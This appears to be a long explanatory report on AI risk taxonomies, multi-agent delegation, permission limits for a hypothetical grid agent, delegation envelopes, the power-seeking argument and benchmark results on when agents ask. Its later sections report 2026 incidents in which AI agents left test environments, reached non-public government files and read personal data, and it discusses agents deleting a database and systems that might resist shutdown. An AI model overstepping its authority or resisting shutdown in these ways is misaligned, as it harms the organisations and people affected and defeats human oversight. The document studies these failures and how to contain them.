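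Two careful people might put the same case in different categories. Suppose a team believes that its system has a 10 per cent chance of making the Earth unsurvivable, deploys it anyway, and the Earth becomes unsurvivable. One person might call this unrecognised misalignment, because a 10 per cent suspicion doesn't amount to recognising the problem. Another might say that it does, and call the deployment voluntary, though the team was gambling and none of the three suggested motives fits well. Such a case is plausible, since Critch and Krueger discuss groups that might accept some existential risk to further a political agenda. The classification also affects the remedy, because better methods of detecting misalignment would help a team that was wrong about its system but might not stop one that knew the risk and accepted it.

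Their example of malice has a similar problem. They imagine an army or terrorist group that builds an unsurvivable system to threaten its enemies, in the "misguided hope of controlling it". If the group believes it could stop the system at any time, it has failed to recognise the system's prepotence, and the sequence of questions should have ended there.

Because the question about prepotence comes first, the error of a team that recognises neither prepotence nor misalignment counts only as unrecognised prepotence. A tally of cases would therefore understate how often developers misjudge alignment. It is also unclear whether a team has recognised prepotence when its members disagree, for example if an engineer warns that a system is prepotent and her managers overrule her.

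All the questions in the tree concern developers, because Critch and Krueger wrote for developers, but the people who delegate consequential decisions are often customers. An electricity company that gives an AI agent control of a regional grid may know things about the grid that the agent's developer never will, and it may make its own mistakes. The tree can still classify a resulting disaster, but only by what the developer knew and intended.

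### Conditions that make the errors more likely

Critch and Krueger also describe four hazardous social conditions that would make these errors more likely. They don't claim that this list is complete.

In an *unsafe race*, two teams compete for the wealth or power that a powerful AI system might bring, and each takes risks that society would consider irresponsible. A race can contribute to all five errors. Teams in a hurry spend less effort checking for prepotence and misalignment, and rivals are less likely to coordinate on what their products might do in combination. Good security is also hard to set up quickly, which makes theft and accidental release more likely. A military group losing the race might even deploy its system deliberately, in a desperate attempt to defeat its rivals by force.

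*Economic displacement* means that AI systems have taken over so much of the economy that most people have nothing left to bargain with. It mainly contributes to uncoordinated development, because no single person or institution would have decided to create such an economy. *Enfeeblement* means that people become physically or mentally weaker through relying on AI. Critch and Krueger connect it with every error except voluntary deployment, since people with poorer judgment would manage dangerous technology worse. Such people would also manage nuclear weapons and other inherited hazards worse, so enfeeblement could cause a catastrophe that involves AI only indirectly.

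The remaining condition is *impaired discussion* of existential risk. Repeated false alarms could teach people to ignore warnings, and the subject could become partisan, as climate change has. Researchers might stop sharing what they know because they think the information is dangerous, or avoid the topic because it sounds like science fiction. In the interview, Critch names euphemism as another cause. Researchers worried about extinction used to say they worked on "AI safety", until some of them were claiming that preventing self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety.

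Impaired discussion probably contributes most to the two errors of recognition. Critch and Krueger describe human overseers who each worry about a rare catastrophe but feel uncomfortable saying so, so their concerns never affect the group's judgment. This problem has no simple cure, because encouraging people to speak more freely would help counter taboos but could also lead to more false alarms.

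Critch and Krueger argue for the links between conditions and errors but do not estimate how strong any of them is. The argument about races is the simplest, since a competitor who spends a month on safety tests loses a month of development time. The argument about enfeeblement depends on how human abilities change over many years, and Critch and Krueger admit that existing research on technology and health is mostly observational, which makes causes hard to identify.

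### Who delegates to whom

Uncoordinated development is the only one of the five errors that requires more than one group of developers. It includes Critch's worry about diffusion of responsibility, though he says such risks are hard to define and he doesn't know how to solve them. To discuss such cases, he and Krueger label each act of delegation with first the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems. Critch began using the labels in a course he taught at Berkeley in 2018, after noticing that his students kept switching between kinds of scenario without saying so.

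- **Single/single:** one electricity company delegates load shedding to one AI agent.
- **Single/multi:** the company uses separate agents for the lines, the batteries and the power stations.
- **Multi/single:** five neighbouring companies share one agent that balances all their networks.
- **Multi/multi:** each of the five has its own agents, which trade electricity with one another.

A company with thousands of employees can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it like one person. Critch and Krueger do not specify how well organised it must be. The number of systems also depends partly on how they are described, since the company's three agents could count as one composite system.

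Using several systems creates problems that do not arise with only one. It may be safe to shut down any one of the three grid agents but dangerous to shut down all of them at once, just as a hospital can manage with one doctor out sick but not with all of them out. A partial shutdown can also be dangerous if the systems left running depend on the ones that were stopped. Pilots cannot take off safely without air traffic controllers, for example, so a procedure that removes the controllers should also ground the pilots.

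When several people share one AI system, most of what helps one of them understand it will help the others. But they also need to be able to discuss it privately. A committee member who thinks the system is misaligned may hesitate to propose shutting it down if it could learn of the proposal and make the shutdown harder. With many people and many systems, it becomes unclear what "understanding" means. Critch asks whether it is enough for each member of a group to understand the systems, or whether the group must also be able to hold a productive meeting about them.

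### Why one system is unlikely to remain alone

Single/single delegation may not last long. According to Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis*, soon after people develop methods that let one stakeholder delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for others to seek a share of control, or for its creators or other institutions to replicate what it can do. They describe four pathways. Suppose a small company builds a system that designs excellent medicines:

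1. Governments and investors want to own or control part of it, because it matters to them.
2. Its creators fall out over how to use it. They may never have discussed the question, because they weren't sure the system would work.
3. The company sells copies.
4. Rival researchers see what the system can do and build their own.

The first two pathways add people and the other two add systems, so the company could soon be in a multi/multi situation without having planned for it.

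The thesis is about incentives, and people do not always act on them. A government could seize the system and forbid anyone to copy it. A more extreme proposal is to make the first system so powerful that it prevents anyone from building another. Critch accepts that this is logically valid but considers it politically and socially crazy, because a plan to take over the world and then save it would alienate everyone whose help its supporters need. If ten laboratories were working on such a plan, he would worry that one would wrongly conclude it had succeeded.

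Using many AI systems does not guarantee independent judgments. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that copies of one AI system can all fail on the same unusual case, and their shared error can look like genuine agreement. Suppose a grid company has five agents check every switching order, and each agent wrongly approves one dangerous order in a hundred. If their errors were independent, all five would approve only one dangerous order in ten billion. If they are copies that make the same errors, all five could approve one in a hundred, and an engineer would see five confident approvals.

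### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell cite this "flash crash" as a real case of harm for which nobody in particular was responsible.

A greatly simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten funds own the same share, which is priced at 100 dollars. To limit losses, each fund has a program that sells once the price has fallen by a set amount, which is 1 dollar for the first fund, 2 dollars for the second, and so on up to 10. Each sale lowers the price by another dollar. When bad news lowers the price to 99, the first program sells. That lowers the price to 98 and triggers the second program, and the selling continues until all ten have sold and the price is 89. The news itself lowered the price by 1 dollar, and the sales that followed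 lowered it by another 10. Every program followed its owner's instructions, and an owner who tested one program alone would have seen it lower the price by only a dollar.

The real crash was more complicated, but the argument holds even if algorithms did not start it, as long as their reactions to one another made it worse. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* calls this kind of mechanism a *robust agent-agnostic process*. The post tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single human or machine is the cause. tkgilbert, a contributor to the post, says that in such cases a market's structure, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, explains the outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms. In the ten-fund example, if one fund gave up its program, another investor would have the same reason to adopt one.

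People intervened after the flash crash and reversed the damage, so it was nowhere near an existential catastrophe. Critch and Krueger infer that unexpected interactions could do much more harm if AI greatly widened what algorithms can do. This is plausible because some physical damage, such as a poisoned aquifer, can't be undone the way an exchange cancels a trade. Nobody knows how likely such an interaction is.

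Critch argues that AI systems which each serve their own owner can still do great harm together, even to an atmosphere that their owners need to breathe, because the harm from each system falls mainly on other people. Suppose 1,000 companies are each run by an AI manager perfectly aligned with the company's owner. Each company can earn its owner 1 million dollars by running a process that does 10 million dollars' worth of damage, spread equally across all 1,000 owners. An owner bears only 10,000 dollars of the damage from her own company, so her manager runs the process and leaves her 990,000 dollars better off. When all 1,000 managers do this, every owner gains 1 million dollars and loses 10 million.

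All the owners would benefit from an agreement to ban the process, and good AI systems might help them negotiate it. Single/single alignment does not cause the damage in this example, but it doesn't prevent the damage unless someone can enforce the agreement.

### Would solving single/single delegation be enough?

An optimist could argue that once AI systems do what their owners want, people can coordinate the use of those systems by ordinary political means. Critch and Krueger mention two precedents: the Montreal Protocol's ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the shared rules, such as TCP/IP, that computers use to communicate over the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, developed and governs these rules by what it calls "rough consensus and running code".

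The Montreal Protocol is better evidence than internet standards, because a country could have profited by continuing to make the chemicals while others stopped. Internet standards mostly reward cooperation, since a computer that does not follow them cannot communicate with the others. A company that slows down for safety while its rivals do not is more like the chemical manufacturers.

On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate unless researchers had prepared technical methods for multi/multi delegation in advance. Besides the flash crash, Critch and Krueger mention the First World War, in which military leaders had not adapted their tactics to machine guns and mustard gas, and an unprecedented number of people died. They also ask readers to imagine that ten years from now half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance greatly, but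 pollution and attempts to seize power might increase just as quickly. The world took 14 years to agree the Montreal Protocol, and the fast thinkers would get through that much thought in about five days, leaving everyone else only those five days to respond.

Critch and Krueger don't predict which view is right. They conclude that it would be wise to work on multi/multi delegation before the world needs it. This is reasonable even for a moderate optimist, because the effort is small compared with the possible harm. Critch is less neutral in the interview. He expects companies to solve single/single alignment because customers pay for products that do what they want, whereas international coordination between AI systems with different owners is difficult and unprofitable. He says a national regulator can make two companies' self-driving cars follow the same rules, but no single regulator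 can do so for the whole world.

He still sees a case for studying single/single delegation first, because an economy of many delegations is made up of single steps. Similarly, a builder who wants a house to stand should know whether clay is strong enough. He disagrees mainly about timing.

### How better alignment could increase the risk

Progress on single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system, could even be harmful. Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on single/single delegation helps researchers understand more complicated cases, but it can make the world less safe if companies use it to release many systems before anyone understands how they will interact.

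A company that doubts whether its nearly prepotent system will follow instructions has a selfish reason to wait. A new method that largely removes that doubt could also make races worse, because the company may be more willing to deploy and its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Their systems might each do what their owners want and still interact badly.

Past success could also falsely reassure people. Turning a machine off is a good safety plan when the machine is simple, and years of success could persuade people that it will always work. But shutting down a system may become politically impossible once it distributes a country's food, and a capable system might prevent people from shutting it down. An excellent record of shutting down weaker systems could therefore make it harder to recognise misalignment in a stronger one.

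Critch also argues that success in single/single alignment shortens the time available for other problems. In his view, a company cannot sell a powerful AI system that nobody can direct, so single/single alignment is what allows AI to be used across the economy. Events since he said this in 2020 suggest that he overstated the point. Companies have released AI agents that still disobey their users, including the coding system that deleted a company's database. Holding back alignment research might therefore leave just as many AI systems in use but make them less reliable. But Critch may be right about the most consequential uses, since a grid company will probably demand more reliability than someone who wants help writing code.

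Critch and Krueger do not recommend abandoning single/single research, but to reduce the pressure to race, they suggest designing powerful systems so that several companies or governments can share control of one. Such a system could, for example, take account of the beliefs and values of several users. Companies and governments would have less reason to hurry if they could have a say without being first. Shared control could also restrain a group willing to risk everyone's lives, particularly if each member of a diverse committee could order a shutdown. However, companies that share control might collude against the public, talk one another into a false consensus, or each assume that someone else is watching for danger. The last of these would bring back the diffusion of responsibility that worries Critch most.

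### Classifying risks by who is accountable

Critch returned to diffusion of responsibility three years later in a taxonomy of AI risks written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and review of AI risk classifications, includes the taxonomy among those found by systematic search. Critch and Russell cover harm to society as a whole, including extinction but also mass unemployment and widespread mistrust. They classify it by whose actions led to it, whether those people were unified and whether they acted deliberately.

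Critch and Russell call the risk *diffusion of responsibility* if no unified group was primarily accountable for creating the technology. Otherwise, its type depends on what the creators expected and intended. The type is *bigger than expected* if they did not expect the technology to have a major effect on society, and *worse than expected* if they expected a major effect but no substantial risk. It is *wilful indifference* if they foresaw a substantial risk but did not intend harm. If they intended harm, it is *criminal weaponisation*, or *state weaponisation* if they acted for a government.

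Critch and Russell illustrate most of these types with stories of ordinary products. In one, a company releases a program that suggests email replies and learns from which ones people send. Users accept more suggestions when the program makes them nervous about offending someone, so it gradually teaches a large part of the population to distrust one another. The company wanted to improve communication, and nobody designed the harmful behaviour. The outcome is worse than expected, but it need not kill anyone. Critch and Krueger's tree leaves it out because they classify only unsurvivable systems.

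The types also call for different precautions. For technology whose impact may be bigger than expected, Critch and Russell want AI systems to take account of how many copies of them are running. A program that advises one person to eat lunch in Central Park gives her a pleasant walk, but if a million copies give the same advice at once, the park becomes unbearably crowded. For wilful indifference, they favour outside audits and AI systems that auditors can understand, because a company making money from a harmful product has little reason to investigate it. For diffusion of responsibility, they propose institutions that can monitor how computing systems interact worldwide, since auditing companies one at a time could miss harm that no single company causes.

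The same event sometimes falls into different categories in the two taxonomies. In every row of this table except the last, the result is assumed to be unsurvivable.

| Scenario | Critch and Krueger | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Companies run by AI together use up the oxygen | Uncoordinated development | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Developers expect a shipping agent to transform world trade safely, but nobody can stop it | Unrecognised prepotence | Worse than expected |
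| A dangerous system leaks from a laboratory that meant only to study it | Involuntary deployment | Bigger than expected |
| A company sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction and deploys for profit | Unrecognised misalignment or voluntary deployment | Wilful indifference |
| Terrorists knowingly release an unsurvivable system to kill people | Voluntary deployment | Criminal weaponisation |
| An army does the same | Voluntary deployment | State weaponisation |
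| The flash crash of 2010 | Outside the classification | Diffusion of responsibility |

Critch and Russell classify the company that gambles better, because they ask whether its leaders foresaw a substantial risk, not whether they recognised a fact. "Indifference" may be an unfair word for people who worried about the risk and took it anyway, but the category clearly covers them. Critch and Russell also separate terrorists from armies, and very different measures would work against each.

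Critch and Krueger's category is more informative for the shipping agent. The agent's developers correctly expected a huge effect on world trade but were wrong about whether anyone could stop it, and "worse than expected" does not identify that mistake. For the laboratory leak, Critch and Krueger's category concerns permission and suggests better locks and background checks, while Critch and Russell's concerns the expected effect on society and suggests that the researchers should have asked what their system would do outside the laboratory before deciding how securely to keep it.

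## How do an AI system's permissions limit the harm it can do?

Both taxonomies classify disasters by what an AI system's developers knew and intended. An electricity company that buys an agent for its control room can't check either very well, and it can't foresee everything the agent might do. But it decides which switches the agent can reach and which it may operate. These decisions cap the damage a mistake can cause, provided something enforces them.

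### Ability, access, permission and behaviour

An AI system's capabilities, affordances, permissions and behaviour are easy to confuse. A *capability* is something the system can do when people have got the best out of it and given it enough resources. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity in its environment that lets it affect the world, such as an internet connection. A *permission* is an authorisation to use a capability through an affordance. The system's *behaviour* is what it actually does, which may fall far short of what it could do.

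| | The grid agent |
|---|---|
| Capability | It can plan a switching sequence for the whole region |
| Affordance | Its software connects to the switches in every district |
| Permission | It may cut up to 50 megawatts for up to half an hour |
| Behaviour | On Tuesday evening it cut 30 megawatts for 12 minutes |

Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any. Another system might have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. Even if an AI agent managing a power grid has never cut more than 30 megawatts in three summers, the engineers still don't know what it would do in a malfunction while connected to every switch in the region.

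The company can limit the agent's permission to 50 megawatts by instructing it not to cut more, or by installing separate software that rejects any larger order. Only the software still works when the agent ignores or misreads its instructions. OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as buying goods, but the training did not prevent its unwanted purchase. Nothing outside Operator enforced this limit, and the same was true of the limit on the coding system that deleted a company's database.

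### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues focus on an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions because people can change these without first settling which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. They think the alternative, identifying dangerous capabilities and keeping them out of AI systems, isn't ready for use. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would be enough for a loss of control, which simpler skills make them up, and how much of each would be too much. For example, they disagree about whether a system would need to be able to copy itself. Several capabilities might also be dangerous only in combination.

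An AI system's deployment context is the environment in which people use it and the job they give it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military environment, but its mistakes matter much less than those of a system that selects targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if malfunctions would have severe effects and if complexity and lack of time make them likely to spread. Their examples include critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

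An AI system can do less harm when its permissions follow the principle of least privilege, a long-established rule in computer security that a program or person should have only the access the job requires. For example, an assistant that manages someone's email doesn't need the internet to answer messages, so the user should not connect it. It doesn't need permission to delete messages either, because archiving them also clears the inbox and the user can get them back. It may need to attach files, but the user can limit it to one folder or approve each message before it is sent. It can check for free time using a calendar that hides the names of appointments.

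Applied to the grid agent, the same steps might look like this:

1. **Classify the context.** Load shedding for five million people is high-stakes, because a mistake can kill and engineers have only minutes to respond.
2. **Trace what else could fail.** The company investigates what a power cut would do to water pumps, phone masts and neighbouring grids, and whether other AI agents would react to it.
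3. **Remove unnecessary affordances.** The agent needs weather forecasts, but a one-way feed can supply them without giving it the open internet.
4. **Narrow the rest with permissions.** The agent has to reach the switches, but it may not cut off hospitals, change its own limits or delete its log.
5. **Weigh the loss of oversight.** Acting without approval saves time in an emergency, so the company allows it for small cuts only.
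6. **Prepare for persuasion.** An engineer may not raise the limit merely because the agent recommends it. A colleague who has not been talking to the agent must agree.
7. **Reassess.** The company repeats these steps whenever it replaces the model or connects it to new equipment.

Suppose an enforced limit lets an AI agent on a power network cut at most 50 megawatts for half an hour without an engineer's approval. If a home uses 2 kilowatts on a hot evening, one bad order can cut off at most about 25,000 homes for that half hour, however badly the agent's judgment has failed. Someone who depends on a ventilator could still die, but the order would directly affect far fewer people than a regional blackout. The limit also creates a risk, because on an evening that calls for a cut of 200 megawatts, the agent has to wait for an engineer, and the delay could bring down the network.

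Stix and colleagues expect these limits to erode over time, because companies and governments will have more to gain from giving AI systems wider access as the systems improve. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarises the framework, recommends making this kind of analysis a standard part of risk assessment, especially for critical infrastructure, defence and AI research. But it also says that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability and access for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control.

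The malfunction can occur without a misaligned goal. When users asked some early language models about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare in their training data. Nobody had predicted this. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, they could not rule out every such fault in advance, so every deployment carries a risk once society is vulnerable. They think most paths from that vulnerable state eventually lead to a loss of control.

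The lack of a guarantee does not establish that conclusion. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent but better safeguards reduce it by a tenth each year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is just under 10 per cent. Stix and colleagues therefore also need to show that safeguards will not improve fast enough. The pressure to widen access is a reason to expect this, but they do not estimate how strong that pressure is.

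### The delegation envelope

An order to cut 40 megawatts is within the grid agent's limit but could still be wrong, perhaps because the agent relied on a broken meter. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a fuller test of whether an agent may act. They define a *delegation envelope* as the set of actions that people have authorised in advance. Each action in it has to meet four conditions:

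- **Semantic:** it is what people asked for. If they asked the agent to protect the network, it does not cut power to save money.
- **Evidentiary:** it rests on acceptable information, such as meter readings less than a minute old.
- **Procedural:** it follows an approved method, which might include checking the neighbouring lines and having a way to reconnect the district.
- **Institutional:** the agent has the authority to take it.

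If $A_t$ is the set of actions available at time $t$, the envelope is

$$D_t=A_t\cap S_t\cap E_t\cap P_t\cap I_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of actions that meet the semantic condition, and $E_t$, $P_t$ and $I_t$ are the corresponding sets for the other three. The symbol $\cap$ means that an action has to belong to all four sets. Even an excellent decision about which district to cut is outside the envelope if the agent has no authority to make it. Armesto and Kolb describe an action by its content, who takes it, with what tool and when, because the same words can be acceptable as a draft but forbidden as a message to a customer.

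An agent often can't be certain that an action meets all the conditions. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which the action is inside the envelope if

$$\Pr[a\in S_t\cap E_t\cap P_t\cap I_t\mid h_t,K_t]\ge\alpha(R(a)).$$

In this formula, $a$ is the action, $h_t$ is what has happened so far, $K_t$ is the set of rules, and $R(a)$ is the severity of the action. The required confidence, $\alpha$, never falls as severity rises. Suppose the company requires 95 per cent confidence to delay charging a battery and 99 per cent to cut off a district. If the four conditions are independent and the agent is 99 per cent confident about each, its confidence that all four hold is $0.99^4$, or about 96 per cent, so it may delay charging the battery but not cut off the district. Where to set these thresholds depends on how harmful a mistake would be compared with a delay.

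The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must either refer the decision to someone with authority or do nothing outside it. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent that rebooks business trips may reserve a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than a fixed amount. It asks about an increase close to that amount, and it may not change an international trip without approval. Similarly, the grid agent might cut 30 megawatts by itself, ask about 49 megawatts when some readings are late, and refer a cut of 200 megawatts to an engineer. The formulas classify every action as either inside or outside, so the company still has to decide how wide the boundary is.

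Permissions need to cover combinations of actions as well as individual ones. Armesto and Kolb point out that a company may let an employee draft one payment and approve another, but forbid the same person from doing both for one payment. Similarly, if the grid company limits only the size of each order, the agent can issue 20 permitted orders of 50 megawatts each and cut off half a million homes, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

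Stricter rules don't always shrink the set of actions an AI agent is allowed to take, because the agent may gain new actions at the same time. If the list of available actions stays the same, stricter conditions can only remove some of them. But a company that tightens its rules on load shedding in the same week that it connects the agent to three power stations may have increased the harm the agent can do.

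Armesto and Kolb have not tested their conceptual framework on a deployed system. Someone also has to estimate the probability in the second formula. If the agent makes the estimate, overconfidence will widen its envelope, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when wrong. An action can also satisfy all four conditions and still be a bad idea, because Armesto and Kolb use "authorised" to mean only that an action follows the institution's rules, and those rules might require the agent to cut off poor districts first.

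### Three routes to consequential action

An AI system can cause serious harm by using authority that people gave it, by taking authority that nobody gave it, or by influencing people who already have authority. Its permissions cover only the first of these. For example, a power company might let an AI agent cut off electricity to a district. The agent might instead find a password for a neighbouring company's switches and use it. Or it might tell an engineer that a line is about to fail, and she might cut off the district herself.

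Permissions limit the authority that people give an agent. If the company never authorises large cuts and its equipment rejects them, a confused agent can't make one through the company's own switches. Permissions do much less to stop an agent from taking authority it wasn't given, because that agent is already doing something it isn't allowed to do. The neighbouring company is protected only if its own system rejects the agent or the agent has no connection to it.

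An agent's influence on people is harder to limit because giving advice may be its job. A cap on the agent's own switching does not apply to an engineer who follows its advice. The company can restrict whom the agent contacts and give engineers meters that do not depend on it. Stix and colleagues suggest considering whether an agent should be able to ask its user for more access. Being able to ask makes the agent more useful, but users may approve requests without thinking about the consequences.

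An agent can also combine these routes, for instance by persuading an engineer to give it a password and then using the password for something she didn't intend. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a safeguard that blocks an essential step reduces the risk of one path to catastrophe, but the total risk remains unclear until someone has examined the other paths. So a company that has carefully limited its agent's switching should not conclude that it has limited the agent's influence.

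### Would an AI system try to take power?

The best-known reason to expect AI systems to take authority is the power-seeking argument, which Joe Carlsmith set out in 2022. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. People build highly capable AI systems that plan and act over many steps to achieve objectives.
2. More resources, continued operation and freedom from interference would help with many different objectives.
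3. Such a system may therefore seek them, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.
4. If its objective conflicts with what people want, it may try to gain control at their expense.

Suppose the grid agent's only objective is to minimise blackouts. It could do better if it also controlled the neighbouring company's power stations and if engineers could not overrule it during a storm. It would have a reason to seek both, even without any hostility towards the engineers. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether a system behaves this way depends on its objective and constraints. It does not follow that every capable system must seek power or resist people who intervene.

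Sceptics reply that intelligence does not by itself bring access to power. An AI system with a brilliant plan for running a region's power stations cannot carry it out without a connection to them, and people can refuse to cooperate. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take existential risk seriously, also deny that extinction follows directly from intelligence. They argue that the danger depends on a system's capability together with its autonomy, its access to the outside world, its ability to persist and how weak the safeguards are.

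This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe. It is less reassuring about systems already connected to banks, power stations and the internet, because they don't have to create their own access. It also assumes that it is hard for a system to get access people did not intend to give it. If organisations leave their systems poorly protected, an agent may need little intelligence and no general plan to gain power.

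### Do current systems recognise when to ask?

Some evidence about present systems comes from tests with harmless, everyday tasks. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) has 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some background and one proposed action. The model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Earlier tests usually merged some of these responses, even though asking which of two files the user means is different from asking for permission to delete one.

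The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that are meant to differ in one respect: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see it. In one pair, the user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent would move an image to the trash, where the user can restore it, in the first version and delete it permanently in the second. Pochampally tested ten models five times on every scenario and compared their choices with labels from three computer science students.

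The models' choices matched the students' majority label in 50.6 to 73.4 per cent of cases, while always asking for permission would have matched it in 47.7 per cent. The models chose to act in 20.2 to 58.8 per cent of the cases where most students thought the agent should not act, and declined to act in 19.4 to 29 per cent of the cases where most students would have let them. A company that reduced only one of these error rates could easily increase the other.

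A high score did not show that a model had noticed what mattered. As a deliberate counterexample, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. It matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did, even though its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose to act just as often when the stakes rose. If the grid agent had the same weakness, it might treat cutting power to a hospital much like cutting power to a car park.

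Models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user had not requested it, each model chose to act 78.3 to 100 percentage points less often. The students were more lenient, and in 8 of the 12 pairs that tested this, most of them would still have let the agent act. So the models recognised the scope of a request when someone showed them a proposed action and asked them to judge it.

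However, the models' answers depended heavily on how Pochampally presented the decisions. Changing the format of the same decisions changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points, but changed another's rate by only 4.2. Armesto and Kolb would call an envelope unstable if it changed when someone reworded the rules. A grid company would want to know that its agent's limits stay the same whether an instruction appears as a menu or a paragraph.

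All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the task themselves. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as jobs to carry out with simulated tools, including a way to ask the user a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgments, but it ended only 4.2 per cent of its jobs with a question. The models didn't necessarily break their limits more often, because an agent may do something safer instead of asking. The cause of the drop is unknown because the two tests differed in several other ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action.

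When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they followed them with 97.3 to 100 per cent accuracy, weighting cases for acting and cases for asking equally. With ordinary written rules, their only mistakes were unnecessary questions. This is encouraging for a company that can state its limits exactly, such as 50 megawatts for half an hour, but less helpful in an emergency that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

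The students' labels are an uncertain standard. All three students agreed on 79 scenarios, two agreed on 70, and the other seven had no majority. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement was 0.543 on whether the agent should act and 0.437 on which of the four responses was right. As computer science students, they may be reasonable judges of file deletion, but they have no special knowledge of which district should have its power cut. They labelled only one scenario as a case for refusal, so the benchmark can't measure how well models refuse. Of the 24 pairs meant to test stakes or reversibility, 13 also differed in some other way.

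Pochampally also summarises AuthorizationBench, an anonymous work under review that measures unauthorised action more directly. It turned 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. Across four models, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than when an attacker had planted malicious instructions. Agents that first asked the user exceeded their authority less often. Because the tasks come from known failures, these percentages probably overstate how often this happens in everyday use, but they show that the failures recur.

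### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Several AI agents exceeded their limits outside simulations in 2026. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* lists earlier cases alongside the Indian ones. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) covers one of the Australian cases.

| Month | Developer | Limit exceeded | Reported effect |
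|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | The boundary of a test environment | Agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and ran code on its servers |
| July (disclosed) | Anthropic | The boundary between a test and outside systems | Claude entered three companies' systems, and the companies did not notice |
| September (apology) | OpenAI | Access controls on an Australian government site | An agent reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal |
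| October (disclosed) | Several companies | The scope of research and evaluation tasks | Agents read business records and personal data at several Indian organisations |

OpenAI apologised to Australia after its agents accessed four government websites. According to iAfrica, the agents wrote files inside the Medicare statistics system, but the company found no evidence that they had accessed anyone's medical or criminal records. In India, agents did read personal data. The journalist Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the country's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced the cases on 15 October after AI companies voluntarily disclosed them. The agency said the agents had "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks" and that none of the affected organisations had detected them.

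CERT-In did not name the AI companies, but an unnamed senior official cited in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* attributed the cases to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had responded to the newspaper. The official said the damage was relatively limited because the companies had found the problem in internal reviews and alerted the government in time. By that account, the Indian cases fall well below Stix and colleagues' threshold for a loss of control.

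The incidents show that AI agents can use access nobody meant to give them. In India, the agents appear to have used access that organisations had left open by mistake, while at Hugging Face they also exploited software flaws. The Indian cases weaken the sceptics' reply to the power-seeking argument, because getting access took no extraordinary intelligence. But the incidents are not good evidence for the argument itself, because an agent can overstep its limits while trying to finish an assigned task, without any wider tendency to accumulate power. The accounts from India also describe no attempt to resist shutdown.

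Nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents exceed their limits, because the reports omit the number of tests that ended without an incident and organisations can't report intrusions they don't notice. The Indian cases also arose during research and evaluation, when developers may push agents harder than an ordinary customer would. But AI developers know more about their agents than most customers do, so an electricity company should not assume that it would contain an agent more reliably than its developer could.

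CERT-In also found criminals using AI agents to attack Indian companies for money. In those attacks, the time between first access and damage had fallen from days to hours. The agents did not need to exceed their permissions, because their operators wanted them to break in. Least privilege protects against an agent's mistakes only if the person setting the agent's permissions wants to prevent harm, so the targeted companies have to rely on their own security.

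The grid company should enforce the agent's limits in equipment the agent can't alter, and keep the agent's log where the agent can't edit it. The company also has to protect its switches from agents it never deployed. According to The Indian Express, agents working with information from an American company reached sensitive information at an IT firm in Noida that did back-office work for that company. The Noida firm was exposed through a client's data, so restricting its own agents would not have been enough.

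## When is delegating to an imperfectly aligned system worth the risk?

A company that has limited what its AI agent can do still has to decide whether to let the agent act within those limits. No agent will share the company's priorities exactly, so waiting for one that does means going without help. Since the 1970s, economists have studied a similar choice, whether managers should delegate decisions to better-informed employees.

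### Delegating to an agent that knows more

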